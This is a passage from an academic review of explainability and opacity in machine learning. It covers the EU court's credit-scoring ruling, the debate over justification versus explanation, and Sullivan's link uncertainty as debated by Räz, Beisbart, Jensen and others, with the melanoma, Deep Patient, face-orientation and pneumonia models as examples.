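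The ruling partly supports Zednik's reading. The judges held that a company does not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They suggested it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

But the right covers more than *why* questions. CK is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used her data. In Zednik's scheme, describing a procedure answers a *how* question. Even the suggestion about different data largely answers a *what* question, since it describes how the output varies with the input. The ruling excludes explanations that CK could not understand, whichever of the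 four questions they answer.

The judges also gave the company's ownership less weight than Zednik does. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims such a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

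The case also shows what Zednik's expert witness might do in practice. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert asked for the data about CK, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that all this could be checked, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. An expert could use this material to check whether the company was telling the truth. But the company still owes CK an explanation she can understand herself, and the judges said that a complicated calculation does not release it from that duty.

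### Justification instead of explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, doubt that explanations are what people like CK need most. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. For example, a man donates blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

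Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME are presented as giving motivating reasons but fail to do so. If a bank's program rejects an applicant called Steve, the bank can use LIME to tell him how much more income would have got him the loan. They call this a rationalisation, because the program never used LIME's simple model and LIME would produce a different one for another applicant. They would rather have people state and defend the moral reasons for a decision, much as an appeals judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without investigating what went on in that judge's mind. They conclude that a right to justification matters more than a right to explanation for people subject to automated decisions, and they explicitly include loan decisions.

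Babic and colleagues are right that an answer to Zednik's *why* question does not make a decision acceptable. Even if people born abroad really did default more often, it could still be wrong for a bank to hold an applicant's birthplace against them. But it is hard to justify a decision without knowing what it was based on. In Babic and colleagues' own example, a transparent program allocates organs by sensible criteria, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People who knew only about the sensible criteria would think the program justified, and they could not object to the car rule until they learned about it.

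In another of their examples, doctors treat the sickest flu patients first and end up refusing treatment to Black patients four times as often as to White patients. Babic and colleagues say the policy may remain justified if the White patients are in fact sicker, but perhaps not if the doctors' measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Telling these cases apart requires finding out what the measure tracks, which is a *why* question in Zednik's sense.

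CK's case raises the same problem. The Vienna court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK did not match the assessment that lost her the contract. A company could offer good reasons for equal weighting, but if the court was right, those reasons would have defended a decision that Dun & Bradstreet never made.

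## Sullivan: understanding the world with a model one does not understand

CK wanted to understand the assessment that led to her being denied a phone contract, but scientists who train a network on medical records are usually less interested in the network than in the diseases. Sullivan separates understanding a model from using it to understand a phenomenon, and argues that a model can help scientists understand the world even if they know little about how it works. In Sullivan's view, the main limit on their understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target phenomenon (the part of the world they want to explain).

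### Schelling's checkerboard

Sullivan begins with a simple model that Thomas Schelling used in 1971 to ask whether neighbourhoods could become racially segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races and left some squares empty as vacant houses. In Sullivan's version, a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. The process ends when no coin has to move.

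A coin away from the edge of the board has up to eight neighbours. If five of the eight are of the other kind (62.5 per cent), the coin stays, although it is in the minority. If six are (75 per cent), it moves. One move can set off another. Suppose a coin has five unlike neighbours and three like it. If one of the three leaves, five of the remaining seven (71 per cent) are unlike, so the coin leaves too. The board ends up segregated even though every coin would have stayed in a mixed neighbourhood.

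This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could produce segregation but not that they did so in any actual city. According to Sullivan, the model explained nothing about real segregation until researchers had evidence about why people move, and some limited evidence arrived about twenty years later. If they had found that institutional racism caused all segregation, Schelling's model would have explained none of it, even though its rule would have been the same. The explanation does not depend on whether someone runs the model on a checkerboard, a Go board or a computer, or on whether anyone knows which coin moved when.

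### When the details do not matter

Sullivan uses the term *implementation black box* for ignorance of how a model carries out a step. Suppose a climate model has to compute factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. A recursive program treats 5! as 5 × 4!, then 4! as 4 × 3!, and so on down to 1, and only then multiplies. An iterative program keeps a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120. Climate scientists don't need to know which program the model uses, but someone who wants to inspect the calculation halfway through does, because the iterative version makes that easier.

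Sullivan allows one exception, which is that people can hardly use a model to explain anything if they know only its inputs and outputs. If all anyone knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, nobody could use it to explain segregation in terms of people's preferences. A factorial program whose workings are hidden is harmless only because people already know what a factorial is.

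Sullivan thinks deep networks are less opaque than this. Developers know how they trained and tested the networks, and can use saliency maps to find out roughly what the networks respond to.

### Moles, medical records and faces

Sullivan compares three deep networks and treats them as equally opaque. They differ in how much evidence connects them to the world.

The network best supported by evidence distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already knew that a mole's appearance is a good guide to whether it is cancerous, and they use appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy. They can therefore use the network to help explain to a patient why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The network may also detect visual patterns that doctors had missed, which they can then investigate. But most of the training images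 showed white skin, and the network is unreliable on other skin tones.

Sullivan considers the worry that the explanation here comes entirely from the doctors' existing knowledge. She replies that scientists can learn something from a model without looking further inside it, even if they eventually discard it.

Deep Patient has weaker evidence behind it. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained it on the records of over 700,000 patients and tested its predictions for 78 medical problems on about 76,000 patients. It did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Sullivan says it can explain how it is possible for a single model to predict many diseases from past records, but not why a particular patient developed one of them. The network was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at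 routine check-ups, so the number of tests did not set future diabetics apart. If so, Deep Patient partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the causes of disease. Sullivan suggests that clinical trials or long-term studies could reduce the link uncertainty.

Link uncertainty is greatest for a network that Wang and Kosinski built to infer sexual orientation from faces, using photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, the network identified the gay person in 91 per cent of pairs of men and 83 per cent of pairs of women. These figures measure how well the network ranks people, not the share it labels correctly. Suppose that 100 out of 2,000 men are gay. A network with a ranking score of about 91 per cent could flag 80 of them along with 285 of the 1,900 straight men, in which case only 22 per cent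 of the men it flagged would be gay.

Wang and Kosinski took their result to support a theory that prenatal hormone exposure influences sexual orientation. The theory predicts that gay people have less gender-typical faces. But as they acknowledged, the network relied partly on grooming and on the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan adds that much of the other evidence counts against the theory. At most, the result shows that a network can guess people's stated orientation from such photographs, and some critics doubt even that.

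The three cases show that the link between model and phenomenon matters. But because the networks are all equally opaque, comparing them cannot show that opacity is harmless. Some may provide more understanding than others because better evidence supports that link, yet all of them might provide more if they were transparent. Testing whether opacity matters would require comparing a transparent model and an opaque one supported by equally good evidence.

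### Räz and Beisbart's reply

The philosophers Räz and Beisbart make the same point about the three cases, but also argue that opacity does limit what scientists can understand with networks. They deny that a network resembles a factorial program, because the factorial can be defined in a line and nobody can define the function that correctly sorts images of handwritten digits. Even if an image has only 28 × 28 pixels, each black or white, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236, and the standard collection contains only 70,000 labelled examples. The function that a trained network computes is also too complicated to state, so networks lack what Creel calls functional transparency.

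Sullivan offers a possible answer in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), a reply to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. Scientists have to know an algorithm's goal, such as identifying melanomas, but often do not need to know how it achieves that goal. Sullivan's own example seems to require more. People who know only that a program turns mixed boards into segregated ones know its goal, but they cannot use it to explain segregation unless they also know the rule about neighbours.

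Räz and Beisbart also think Sullivan expects too much of saliency maps. A map might show that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, which would be a good reason to reject the network. But each map describes how the network responds to small changes in one image, and the network may respond quite differently to a similar image. People might need a huge number of maps to work out what the network does in general.

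Some saliency maps may not be a good guide even to a single image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes two tests, one that randomises the network's weights and one that randomises the labels in its training data. If a method produces much the same map after either change, the map cannot be revealing what the network learned. Simple gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed.

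*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images. When the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. It is therefore unclear which methods to trust, particularly as nobody knows what the correct map would be. A map that highlights the snow is still useful evidence of a fault, but a sensible-looking map does not show that the network is sound.

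Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that researchers do not fully understand why deep networks do well on new cases. Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on training images, which left no general pattern to learn. The networks learned the shuffled labels anyway, so they must have memorised them. Yet such networks also do well on new images when trained on the correct labels, which memorising alone would not allow. Existing theories could not explain the difference. Researchers have made progress since, but Räz and Beisbart report no agreed explanation. So for all scientists know, a successful network may rely on features that have little to do with why things happen.

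### Asthma and pneumonia

Räz and Beisbart mention a model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital, a case Sullivan discusses in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022). Medical researchers wanted to send low-risk patients home, and a neural network predicted most accurately who would die. They then trained a more interpretable model on the same data and found that it rated patients with asthma as very low risk. These patients had survived because hospitals immediately put them in intensive care. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and they did not put the network into use.

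A better theory of why networks generalise might not have helped. Such theories usually concern new cases that resemble the training data. Asthma patients at the same hospitals would have continued to survive, so the network could have kept predicting their outcomes accurately while being dangerously wrong about asthma patients at home. The case supports the narrower claim that scientists need to know which features a network uses.

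The asthma case also supports Räz and Beisbart's claim that understanding a model and securing its link to the world cannot be cleanly separated. The researchers needed both a fact about the model, that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a fact about hospitals, that asthma patients received intensive care. Similarly, one reason to doubt the link between the face network and hormones is that the network responds to grooming.

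Sullivan partly accepts this. In replying to Tamir and Shech, Sullivan says that knowing which features matter in a model can help scientists decide how to reduce link uncertainty. Tamir and Shech had suggested that networks help people understand relationships within the data, and that it is inappropriate to expect networks to provide causal explanations. Sullivan objects that this treats the model as what scientists want to understand, when it is only a means. Scientists can use a network to find a possible cause and then look for evidence elsewhere. The remaining disagreement with Räz and Beisbart is largely about how much scientists must know about the network to do this.

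It is also about what counts as understanding. Räz and Beisbart agree that networks can improve people's grasp of how things in some domain are connected, for instance by revealing correlations. They call this *objectual understanding* and contrast it with *explanatory understanding*, knowing why something happens. They also doubt that Deep Patient gives how-possibly explanations of disease, because showing that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records does not identify even a possible cause of it.

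### Higher stakes

Sullivan gives transparency a larger role in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, also from 2022. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Many philosophers think that scientists should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, and Sullivan applies this to models. People have used theories that faces reveal character to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people suffer discrimination in much of the world. Scientists should therefore demand more evidence for the face network than for the melanoma network before they accept that either explains anything.

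Some of that evidence has to come from outside the model. But Sullivan argues that scientists also need to know more about how the model works, because they have to extract its patterns before they can compare them with the world. With the face network, they should check carefully whether a prediction would change if someone had a different hairstyle or jaw. A rough check may be enough for a network that reads handwritten digits. When the stakes are high, a more reliable method can be worth paying for even if it requires expensive computing.

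The harm a mistake would do has no bearing on whether an explanation is true, but Sullivan's argument is about when scientists are entitled to accept a model as explanatory. It still qualifies the original claim considerably, because the same degree of opacity may now prevent understanding in one case but not in another.

### Does the network contain an explanation?

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart returns to the debate and asks what a scientist understands after training a network, running it once and getting a correct prediction, while knowing little about what happens inside it. Suppose the network has correctly forecast a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm occurred, the scientist needs a correct explanation, good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different conditions.

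Beisbart reconstructs the forecast as an argument. One premise gives the earlier temperatures, pressures and so on. The other states that the weather depends on those values in the way the network calculates. The forecast follows, but the second premise is not a known law of nature and does not identify a cause. Traditional weather simulations, by contrast, use the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Networks now rival and sometimes outperform such simulations. The networks may have learned something that would explain the weather, but scientists usually cannot tell.

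In one study, researchers trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

Beisbart therefore thinks that reducing link uncertainty may not help. Scientists could have excellent evidence that a network tracks real correlations and still have no explanation. Sullivan could reply that this is the wrong kind of evidence, since explaining segregation required evidence about its causes. Beisbart finds Sullivan's definition unclear on this point. The criticism has some justification, because "evidence connecting the model to its target" could mean evidence about correlations or evidence about causes.

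Beisbart is more optimistic about running a model many times with different inputs. Climate researchers did this with another kind of machine learning model, which reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences such as greenhouse gases. This suggests that those influences are at least part of the cause. The researchers needed to know that the model got the relevant correlations right and that they had not left out another cause, but they did not need to know the model's inner workings. This example fits Sullivan's position well.

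Transparency alone would not provide an explanation either. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, imagine a model that predicts perfectly and a perfectly accurate account of what the model does. They argue that scientists would still not know whether the phenomenon works the same way. For example, a program might forecast storms from a falling barometer. Scientists could understand the program completely, and its forecasts could be excellent, but falling barometers do not cause storms. They would need independent theory or experiments to find out what does.

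### Link or mechanism?

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan misidentifies what scientists are missing. Schelling invented a mechanism and had no evidence that it operated in real cities. A machine learning model, by contrast, finds real dependencies in data about the world, but scientists do not know which causal mechanisms produce those dependencies. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty* and compares machine learning models to phenomenological models, which describe regularities without explaining them. Kepler's laws, for instance, describe how the planets move but not what keeps them in orbit.

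Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, draw the same comparison and argue that people build these models mostly without relying on the theories of the science concerned. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, explains that accurate predictions do little to reduce mechanism uncertainty because, in the complex data where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same observations.

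Jensen's term fits the pneumonia case better than Sullivan's. The connection between asthma and survival was real, and the researchers' mistake would have been to overlook the intensive care that produced it. Sullivan could count this as link uncertainty, since the original article requires evidence about causes as well as correlations. But Jensen's term makes it clearer that more tests of predictive accuracy would not have solved the problem. The term is less helpful for the melanoma network's failures on darker skin. Even if doctors knew exactly how melanoma changes the look of a mole, the network would still be unreliable for patients with skin tones largely missing from its training images.
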